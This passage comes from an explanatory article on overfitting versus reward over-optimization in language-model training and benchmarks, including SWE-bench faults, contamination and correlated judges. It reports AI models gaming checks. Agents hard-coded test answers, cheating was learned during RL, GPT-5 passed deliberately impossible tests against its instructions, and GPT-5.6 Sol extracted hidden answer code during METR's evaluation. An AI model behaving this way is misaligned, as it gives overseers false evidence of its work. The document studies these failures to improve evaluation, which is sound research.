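The two formulas look alike but limit different things. Russo and Zou bound an apparent gain that comes from luck, whereas Aouad and colleagues bound a real gain in gold score. The same argument applies to a reward model's errors. If the errors have a light tail and standard deviation σₑ across the starting policy's answers, K nats of optimization can widen the proxy gap by at most σₑ√(2K). The formula measures the strength of selection, so it is the same whether the selected quantity is luck, quality or a grader's mistake.

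### More questions, same grader

Now suppose that an automatic grader scores the 100 checkpoints and accepts some wrong answers if they are written in a certain style. The checkpoints differ in how often they use that style. This adds an error to each checkpoint's score that is the same on any set of questions and has a standard deviation of one point across checkpoints. The table shows how many points the winner's score is above the true accuracy of 70%, on average.

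| Questions in the test set | Lead on the test set | Lead on new questions, same grader | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 210,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

With 2,100 questions, luck and the grader's mistakes contribute equally to the winner's lead, and testing on new questions removes the half that was luck. With 210,000 questions, luck has almost no effect, so the choice depends almost entirely on the grader's mistakes. The winner's score then stays nearly the same on new questions, although the winner is no better than the other 99. Using a hundred times more data reduced the total inflation but increased the part that new questions cannot reveal.

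A team can even correct for luck without new data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how much to lower a high score. The team has to know the size of the noise, which for a test set it can calculate from the number of questions. No such formula gives the size of the grader's error, so someone has to check the grader against better judgments.

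### Test sets that researchers use again and again

After a public test set is first used, researchers choose new models partly because of how earlier ones scored on it, so the held-out data slowly become something like training data. The metric never changes, so any resulting inflation in scores is overfitting. In practice, this inflation has been smaller than theory allows.

The classic evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). They rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for almost a decade, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test. The best model on the original ImageNet test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

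Simple selection is too weak to explain drops of this size, even after ten years of tuning on the same images. At 95% accuracy, a score on CIFAR-10's 10,000 original test images has a standard error of 0.22 points. By the formula above, even the best of a million equally good models would gain little more than one point by luck. Researchers who adapt to each result can inflate scores further, so Recht and colleagues looked for signs of adaptation. If later models had improved by adapting to the old images, they should have lost more accuracy on the new ones, but they lost less. Each extra point on the original test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking of models barely changed.

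The researchers instead attribute the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images, which is a distribution shift. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from correctly labelled photographs. The versions differed in how readily paid workers had recognized each image as an example of its class. Average accuracy on them differed from that on the original test by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points. The study cannot exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same number of points, because that would leave the slopes and the ranking unchanged.

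Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much tuning on the test set inflates scores by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 settings and compared the one that did best on validation data with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set gave a statistically significant advantage on every benchmark, but the advantage was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in their main results. On CIFAR-10, nearly half the runs showed no advantage, almost always because both methods had picked the same setting. Rankings hardly changed when every model was tuned the same way, though a team that tunes on the test set still gains an unfair edge over one that doesn't.

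One explanation for such mild results, from Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, is that researchers mostly react to clear new records, so each test reveals little about the test set. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) show that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports many criteria, because a model can then set a record under many different weightings. For a fixed number of criteria, the test-set size needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With enough criteria, it grows with the square root of that number. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the required size in the first case and multiplies it by ten in the second.

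Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with programs that send each prompt to one of two models, and made up to 32,768 submissions. When the feedback covered separate tasks, in 95% of trials the final program ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When the feedback reported only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem arises in ordinary development.

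A second explanation is that good strategies are simple. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents develop models against a validation set and then compressed each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. New agents that had the prompt and the training data but not the validation set largely matched the original results. The researchers then gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation metric was more than 10% better than the held-out metric, and the new agents could not reproduce those gains.

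A strategy that exploits a flaw in the metric would easily pass this test. The instruction "Write longer, more confident answers" is only a few tokens long, and any new agent could follow it and earn the same undeserved reward.

### What the unified view is good for

The shared formula explains why some precautions help against both overfitting and over-optimization. Early stopping and regularization can limit how strongly the final model depends on its score, which limits how much any error in that score can grow. The formula also gives teams a reason to count the models they compared before announcing the best result.

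The unified view is much less useful for deciding what to collect next, because "improve the proxy" can mean adding examples or changing the score. Someone who sees both runs in the first section's invented example as Goodhart's law might treat run B as a worse case of run A's problem and gather more prompts for it. More prompts would barely help, because almost all of run B's shortfall is a proxy gap.

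Some results need both fresh data and a better measure. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, companies could test several variants in private and publish only the best. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta tested 27 private variants before launching Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants had independent errors in their scores, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high through luck alone. A new round of votes would remove that lucky gain, but not any advantage the variant had gained from a confident tone that appealed to voters.

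## Do tests and answer keys remove the problem?

Tests and answer keys remove the errors that come from fitting a reward model, but they don't prevent overfitting or over-optimization. A model can overfit by memorizing problems or solutions it saw in training. It can also learn to pass the checks without doing the task, which can lead to over-optimization. If the tests are faulty, optimizing for them can also encourage overfitting, because memorizing the expected solution may be the only reliable way to pass.

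### A program as the judge

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and assigns the reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For a math problem, it compares the final answer with a stored one. For a coding problem, it runs the policy's code and checks the output. Developers train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 this way.

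RLVR has no reward model to fit, so it avoids a reward model's sampling and coverage errors. Label error remains, because what the program accepts can differ from what the makers want. Wang and colleagues note that people often assume RLVR is safe from reward hacking because it has no reward model.

How far a test or answer key can differ from the real goal depends on the task. In mathematics, matching the stored answer is nearly the same as solving the problem, as Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Countdown-Code*. But the check ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess with an invented derivation gets the same reward as a valid proof. Software leaves much more room for error because a few tests have to represent every input the code will receive.

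### A function that passes every test

Suppose the task is to write a function that gives the number of days in February for any year of the Gregorian calendar. The policy can see four tests, for 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024, and writes this:

```
def days_in_february(year):
    return {2020: 29, 2024: 29}.get(year, 28)
```

The function returns 29 for 2020 and 2024 and 28 for every other year, so it passes all four tests.

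Now suppose the team has held back ten more tests, for other years picked at random between 1901 and 2099. The function is right for about three quarters of those years, so it has about a 6% chance of passing all ten. With three hidden tests, the chance would be more than 40%. Enough hidden tests of the same kind will therefore usually expose special-casing.

They can't expose this function at all:

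```
def days_in_february(year):
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
```

A leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 is right for every year from 1901 to 2099. It is wrong for 1900 and 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. More hidden tests from the same range would not catch the error unless someone thought to test a year like 1900.

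Hidden tests are worse than useless if their expected answers are wrong. Suppose the person who wrote the tests also used the four-year rule and so listed 1900 as a leap year. The correct function would then fail and the faulty one would pass, and further tests from the same person would repeat the mistake.

The policy that wrote the lookup function may not have overfitted its training problems, even though the function overfits its tests. If training has rewarded special-casing, the policy will also special-case the visible tests of held-out problems. Its pass rate on visible tests will be as high on those problems as on the training problems, so it can keep writing overfitted programs with no generalization gap.

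*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tried hidden tests on 154 hard programming problems. Coding agents could read and edit the visible tests, but the researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the 145 problems with sound tests, six solutions by Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. The researchers judged that one of the six had hard-coded answers, three used a heuristic that didn't solve the general problem, and two were honest attempts with a mistake. Three more heuristic solutions passed the hidden tests too, because the tests covered too few kinds of input.

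The hidden tests caught half of the heuristic solutions that had passed the visible ones. No hard-coded solution to a problem with sound tests passed all the hidden tests. The numbers are small, but they match the February example. The results also show why failing a hidden test doesn't prove that a model gamed the visible ones, as Khalifa and colleagues point out.

### Learning to cheat from the reward

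Khalifa and colleagues wanted to see such behaviour develop in training, so they built a task in which both the proxy and the goal are exact. The policy has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can change either. The proxy is whether the test passes, and the goal is whether the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. The training reward included the proxy and a small formatting term, but not the goal.

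Of eight publicly available models trained in this way, only two learned to cheat, and the rest got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then took the six other models and, before reinforcement learning, trained them on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. All of these solutions had passed the test, but about 1.2%, fewer than 200, had done so by cheating. Several of the models then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters ended up cheating on 96% of problems, while a Llama model of similar size never learned to cheat.

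Removing the cheating examples beforehand kept the Qwen model's cheating near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly. Those few examples therefore caused the cheating. This fits the covariance identity from the third section, which implies that reward can increase a rare behaviour but not one that is absent.

In the runs with preliminary training, the pass rate climbed while the share of problems really solved collapsed. This is over-optimization in the strict sense, with no reward model involved. The habit also carried over to HumanEval, a separate set of coding problems. Among the Qwen model's solutions that passed the visible tests there, the share that exploited them was 3% before any of this training and 38% after it. The model had learned to override the test program in the arithmetic task, but on HumanEval the typical exploit was to hard-code the visible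 answers. (Another language model identified these cases and agreed with human reviewers only moderately to substantially, so the percentages are approximate.)

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports a similar comparison for a much larger model. One benchmark found exploits in 0.6% of cases for DeepSeek-V3 and in 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant trained further with reinforcement learning. The comparison covers one model family under one protocol, so it can't show how much such training raises the rate in general.

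### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures test exploitation without judging each solution. It alters the tests of existing coding problems so that no correct solution can pass. For example, if the description implies that f(2) is 4, the altered test might require 5. The instructions tell the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that contradicts the description. A model can therefore pass only by violating the instructions.

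On 349 problems adapted from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, GPT-5 passed 76% when the researchers changed one expected value in the tests and 54% when they instead added a test that contradicted an existing one. On 103 shorter, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9% with one changed value. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest ones.

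These figures measure what a model does when the check and the task conflict. They don't show how often it cheats in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually passes. A single changed value may also look like a correction to the description, although the instructions told the models whether to follow the check or the description.

Such conflicts also occur by accident. *EvilGenie* included nine problems whose tests reject some valid answers or break the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers in four of these nine, compared with one of the 145 problems with sound tests. Claude Code did so in three of the nine and three of the 145. The researchers noticed two of the nine faulty problems only while reviewing the agents' runs, which may exaggerate the contrast. Still, for some of these problems an honest solution has almost no chance of passing, so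 only solutions that exploit the test earn the reward.

### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a bug report or feature request in a public Python project. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. It passes if its fix satisfies the hidden tests that accompanied the human programmer's repair. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that software engineers had checked for fairness, and it became a standard measure of coding ability.

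In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them:

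| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand implementation details that the description doesn't specify | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for functions that the description doesn't request | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs but the description mentions only one.

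The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model kept failing. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Auditing failures also makes it easier to find tests that reject correct fixes than tests that accept incorrect fixes. Tests of the second kind will mostly be among the problems that models pass.

These faults make the proxy gap negative, since the score is lower than the share of fixes that work. Contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or solutions in a model's training data, raises scores instead. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a problem's identification number. This shows that each model had seen part of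 the benchmark, but OpenAI does not report how much.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect on scores by disguising the problems. They rephrased the descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. The pass rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same disguises left pass rates unchanged on problems newer than the models, which suggests that the disguised code was not simply harder to work with.

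Some of the lost points may not be due to overfitting. Renaming everything in Django, a popular web framework, keeps a model from using its memory of particular bugs, but also its general knowledge of Django, which is useful to anyone who works with the framework. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites research in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for files outside it. The second figure suggests how much a model can know or guess without having seen the benchmark.

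Memory seems to matter most on hard problems. *BenchChecker* (2026) recalculated the scores of the ten best submissions after excluding cases it had flagged as contaminated. On SWE-bench Verified, their overall scores fell by at most 11.8% of their value. On problems in the benchmark's one-to-four-hour category, all ten scores fell by more than 20%, while on shorter problems they fell by less than 10%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark, overall scores fell by up to 55.9%.

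Training on the test problems is a more direct kind of overfitting than repeatedly using the same test set. Some developers now correct for it. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened the SWE-bench problems for signs of memorization and excluded the flagged ones from the headline scores it reported for Claude Opus 4.7.

### How the two faults feed each other

If a test requires a name that the description doesn't give, a model that has seen the original fix has an advantage over one that only understands the bug. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1.

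Thirty-one problems are worth 6.2 points on this benchmark, slightly more than the best score rose in six months. OpenAI doesn't show that memory explains all of them, and a model could sometimes guess a conventional name. But the comparison shows that remembering a few details could easily be mistaken for progress.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 problems with sound tests and 100 with faulty tests, which require a name not given in the problem. Two models can each write a working fix for 80% of the problems in each group. One model has no memory of the benchmark and fails the tests on all 100 faulty problems. The other remembers the required names for 50 of the faulty problems that it can fix.

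| | No memory | Remembers 50 names |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the benchmark | 64% | 74% |
| Score on new problems with tests of the same quality | 64% | 64% |
| Fixes that really work | 80% | 80% |
| Generalization gap | 0 | 10 |
| Proxy gap | −16 | −16 |

The second model leads by ten points on the benchmark, although the two are equally good. Its score of 74% is also closer to the true figure of 80%, because memorized answers partly make up for the faulty tests. Anyone who compared only those two figures would see a six-point gap and miss two larger errors that partly cancel.

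If a team trained a model on these problems, the reward would strengthen recall. On a faulty problem, a correct fix earns nothing if it uses a name the test doesn't expect, while the remembered fix earns full reward. Contamination can also hide faulty tests. OpenAI looked for them among the problems that o3 often failed, so the audit would have missed any that o3 reliably passed from memory.

Using new problems prevents models from recalling memorized answers, but the tests can still be faulty. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding much less contamination in it. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation. Some of those tasks had overly strict tests, and others had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass.

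### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can make an evaluation impossible to summarize in one number even when the evaluators detect much of it. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same evaluation:

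| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its result by exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Hidden tests are of little use if the model can find them. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

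The highest estimate is the one automatic scoring would produce if nobody checked how the model had passed. The lowest is closer to the goal, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model at this level. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. More runs of the same kind could narrow the intervals, but METR would still have to decide how to count attempts that passed by cheating.

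METR relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. It worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text, but says it changed no conclusions as a result.

### Points for guessing

An answer key can reward the wrong behaviour even when every stored answer is correct and nobody cheats. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider scoring that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Abstaining therefore never scores better on average than guessing, however uncertain the model is.

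Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 68 on average and gives 32 wrong answers. It will gain about the same eight points on any new set of such questions, so the gain is not overfitting. Confident guessing does raise the score, so a model trained on that score should learn to do it. Whether users are better off depends on how much a wrong answer harms them.

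Kalai and colleagues propose to state that cost in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a mistake costs one point. The 20% guess is then worth −0.6 points, and the guessing model's total falls from 68 to 36, well below the 60 it would earn by abstaining. With t = 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of two points, but the formula gives three.)

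Few of the main benchmarks score answers this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones, and nine, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". Only WildBench, in which a language model grades answers against a rubric, allowed partial credit.

The training reward matters in the same way. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports an experiment that gave one point for either a correct answer or an explicit admission of uncertainty, and none for a wrong answer. After this training, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters that had rarely abstained before did so on 55% of the factual questions in the PopQA dataset. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 22% to 40%. It mostly abstained where it would otherwise have been wrong, but it also gave somewhat fewer correct answers overall.

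This reward also has a loophole. If abstaining earns c points, a correct answer earns one and a wrong answer earns none, answering raises the expected reward only when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than c. At c = 1, a model that always said "I don't know" would earn the maximum. The trained model hadn't gone that far, but stronger optimization could push it that way. A smaller credit avoids this. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

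## How can you tell which of the two you have?

A team can tell overfitting from over-optimization by comparing the three scores from the first section: the proxy score on training prompts, the proxy score on held-out prompts, and a judge's estimate of how well the model meets the goal on held-out prompts. This works only if the judge doesn't make the same mistakes as the proxy, and finding such a judge is the hard part.

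### The procedure

1. Score the policy's answers to training prompts and to held-out prompts with the same proxy.
2. Score the held-out answers again with a judge whose errors are independent of the proxy's.
3. Repeat this at several checkpoints and plot the three scores against training steps or KL divergence.
4. Edit some answers so that only their length, format or tone changes, and see whether the proxy's score moves.

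For the first step, the team should randomly split its prompts into a training set and a held-out set before training, then sample fresh answers to both in the same way after training. The reward logged during training is a poor substitute for the reward on fresh answers, because it often includes the KL penalty and comes from a policy that was still changing.

Comparing raw scores on training and held-out prompts can still mislead. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so it may score every answer to one prompt higher than every answer to another, even if the answers are no better. Measuring the gain over the starting policy on each set of prompts removes this effect. Suppose the average reward rises from 1.2 to 3.2 on training prompts and from 0.9 to 2.8 on held-out prompts. The final scores differ by 0.4, but the gains are 2.0 and 1.9, so the generalization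 gap is 0.1.

The second step depends on how closely the judge's errors follow the proxy's. Let σₚ and σⱼ be the standard deviations of the proxy's and the judge's errors, and ρ the correlation between them. If all errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, optimization that raises the proxy's average error by one point raises the judge's by ρσⱼ/σₚ. The comparison therefore reveals only this share of the true proxy gap:

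1 − ρσⱼ/σₚ.

With equally large errors and a correlation of 0.5, half of the gap stays hidden however many answers the judge scores.

In the third step, a plot against training steps shows which checkpoint to keep, while a plot against KL divergence makes it easier to compare runs that moved at different speeds. Lambert notes that a very large KL divergence can also point to a bug. To confirm a decline, the team can compare the best checkpoint with the last one on new prompts, which are needed because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. With 1,000 prompts, a win rate of 45% for the last checkpoint would be clear evidence that quality fell.

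These are the patterns to look for:

| Pattern | Proxy on training prompts | Proxy on held-out prompts | Judge on held-out prompts | Edits that add no quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fault | Rises | Rises about as much | Rises, perhaps by less | Barely move the proxy |
| Overfitting | Rises | Rises much less, or falls | Follows the held-out proxy | Barely move the proxy |
| Over-optimization | Rises | Rises about as much | Rises, then falls | Raise the proxy but not the judge |
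| Both faults | Rises | Rises much less | Rises, then falls | Raise the proxy but not the judge |
| Judge shares the proxy's error | Rises | Rises about as much | Rises about as much | Raise both the proxy and the judge |

A falling judge score can mean either over-optimization or overfitting. If the proxy score on held-out prompts falls too, the proxy has measured the decline correctly and the policy has overfitted.

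The three curves look the same whether the run is sound or the judge has the same error as the proxy. You can distinguish these cases only with the edits or a better judge.

### Changing one feature at a time

Comparing the average reward of long and short answers can't show whether a reward model rewards length, because the long answers may also contain more facts or fewer typos. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to rewrite each text by changing one attribute and nothing else, but it changed other things too. In one test, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked for versions that began with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos.

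Their solution is to rewrite the review twice. The second rewrite restored the opening vowel but left the typos corrected, and the review again scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero for the opening vowel, which is correct. The method works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the attribute under test. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

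On several leading reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. This is consistent with the growth in length that other researchers measured after training, because double rewriting measures how the reward model responds to length itself, while the covariance identity uses the simple correlation between length and reward to predict whether training will increase length.

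A proxy that responds to an edit isn't necessarily wrong, since readers may value the same feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore also collected human judgments in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used double rewriting to make 100 pairs of answers for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of reward models and general-purpose language models.

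Reward models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs. Their choices differed from people's in about 15% of those pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. For jargon and vagueness, they differed in more than half. A team that measured only how the reward models responded to each feature would have worried most about lists, where the models' choices mostly matched people's.

An edit can also damage an answer. *DynaCF* (2026), which uses such edits to train reward models, includes checks against this. It shortens a preferred answer only if it is much longer than the rejected one, and discards edits that share too few tokens with the original. The limits are stricter for mathematics and code, where a small change can make a correct answer wrong.

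Edits can only test features that someone has thought of. If the judge's score falls but no edit changes the proxy's score, the policy may have found a feature that nobody has tested.

### What each judge can see

The table lists the tools a team might use to check a proxy. A reward model has three sources of error. Sampling error comes from too few comparisons, coverage error from comparisons that don't include answers like the policy's, and label error from raters who reward the wrong thing.

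| Instrument | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| More held-out prompts, same proxy | Overfitting by the policy | Any error in the proxy |
| Second reward model from the same data | Errors that vary with the random seed, and sampling error if each model gets its own half of the data | Label error, and coverage error that both models share |
| Reward model or judge from another model family | Errors peculiar to the proxy's family | Errors common to both families, including label error if they learned from similar ratings |
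| Quick raters | Sampling and coverage errors that are obvious at a glance | Label error that comes from their own habits, such as trusting a confident tone |
| Expert raters with time | Much of the label error, such as false claims and faulty reasoning | Rare faults in a small sample, slow effects on users, and mistakes beyond the experts' knowledge |
| Tasks with known answers | Wrong answers, however persuasive | Memorized answers, faults the key doesn't cover, and errors in the key, like those in the SWE-bench audits |

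Raters who judge quickly are a good check on whether a reward model has misread what raters prefer, but a poor check on whether those preferences should be rewarded. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the features that best predict which answer people choose.

Experts catch more faults but read fewer answers. If a fault appears in 1% of answers, an expert who reads 100 of them has a 37% chance of never seeing it. The expert would have to read about 300 to bring that chance down to 5%.

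A judge from another model family is cheap to run and can read thousands of answers, so its independence matters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often model judges make the same mistakes. Each judge chose the better of two answers, and the researchers compared its choices with reference labels. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Across a wider set of frontier models, judges' errors were about as correlated between companies as within the same company.

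If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The three frontier judges are therefore worth about 1.4. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models, with an average correlation of 0.21, are worth about 3.5. Treating every vote as a separate observation overstates the evidence. When Hossain and colleagues did this on repeated samples of 100 pairs, up to 28% of the samples showed a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each pair once.

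If a proxy and a judge had errors of equal size with a correlation of 0.56, the earlier formula implies that the judge would reveal only 44% of the proxy gap. This estimate is rough because the study measured whether choices were right or wrong, rather than errors in a score.

The true correlation may also be lower than 0.56, because wrong reference labels can make independent judges look correlated. Suppose two judges each err independently on 4% of pairs, and 4% of the labels are wrong. Both judges will usually disagree with a wrong label, so both are counted as wrong. Their measured accuracy is 92%, as in the study, and their measured errors have a correlation of 0.46, although their real mistakes are independent. The researchers tested random label changes on the ten open-weight judges and found little effect, but those judges made many more mistakes of their own, so a few wrong labels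 mattered less.

Other evidence also suggests that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for models having the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and a different, cheaper kind of judge, but could not determine the cause.

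Kim, Garg and colleagues also used some models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. A model acting as judge overrated less accurate models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated more accurate ones, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. A policy that becomes more accurate than its judge can therefore appear to get worse while it is still improving.

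A weak judge with independent errors can still be useful, since its random mistakes average out over many prompts. But they also pull win rates towards 50%. If a judge picks the better answer 66% of the time, a true win rate of 80% appears as

0.66 × 80% + 0.34 × 20% = 59.6%.

A perfect proxy would appear to have a proxy gap of about 20 points. A team can correct for this if it has measured the judge's accuracy, a, on pairs with trusted labels. For an observed win rate q, the true win rate is (q + a − 1) / (2a − 1), assuming the judge is equally accurate whichever policy wrote the better answer. A decline between checkpoints is easier to interpret, because a judge whose accuracy stays constant and above 50% still gets the direction of the change right.

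### Testing the reward before training

The full procedure requires training a policy, which wastes compute if the reward turns out to be faulty, so developers usually first test how often the reward model ranks a good answer above a bad one. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 designs for such tests to see which best predicted what happens under optimization.

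They used mathematics problems, where the goal is a correct answer. For each of 14 reward models, they drew 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems and applied best-of-n. They then fitted a curve f to the goal scores and a curve g to the proxy scores, with x as the square root of the KL divergence, and calculated

γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx,

taking both integrals over the whole range of optimization. Kim and colleagues call γ the degree of over-optimization, but it really measures the proxy gap relative to the goal score, not a fall in that score.

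Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so a small test set that predicts it would save a lot of computing. Each test set design measures how often the reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one. The table shows how much of the variation in γ some of these designs explained (r²) for two policies.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | MetaMATH policy | Llama 3 policy |
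|---|---|---|---|
| One, by a person | One, by GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, by GPT-4o | One, by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One by GPT-4o, in three styles | One by GPT-4o, in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Three, by randomly chosen models | Three, by randomly chosen models | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The design with human-written answers, which resembles the mathematics part of the widely used RewardBench benchmark, predicts almost nothing. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could separate right answers from wrong ones by length. Answers from many models worked much better than restyled versions of one answer. A stricter test, which requires all three right answers to outscore all three wrong ones, raised the figures to 0.94 and 0.84.

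The test design that best predicted γ was not the one that best predicted results after PPO training. One design had an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO results, where another design exceeded 0.83. With only 14 reward models, this difference could be chance. The researchers still sensibly advise against designing a test only to match γ, because γ depends on the optimization method. They also tried their approach with nine reward models on code, where it beat existing benchmarks, and on safety, where the results were less clear.

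A reward model can do well on such tests and still encourage one particular fault. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with robots whose reward came from models that score camera images. In one task, the robot was told to open the middle drawer, and a simulator recorded which drawer it actually opened.

After training against a reward model called Robometer, the robot succeeded in 27% of attempts, up from 17%, but it also failed by opening the wrong drawer in 25%, up from 14%. Training on the simulator's own record of success instead raised the success rate by 14 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

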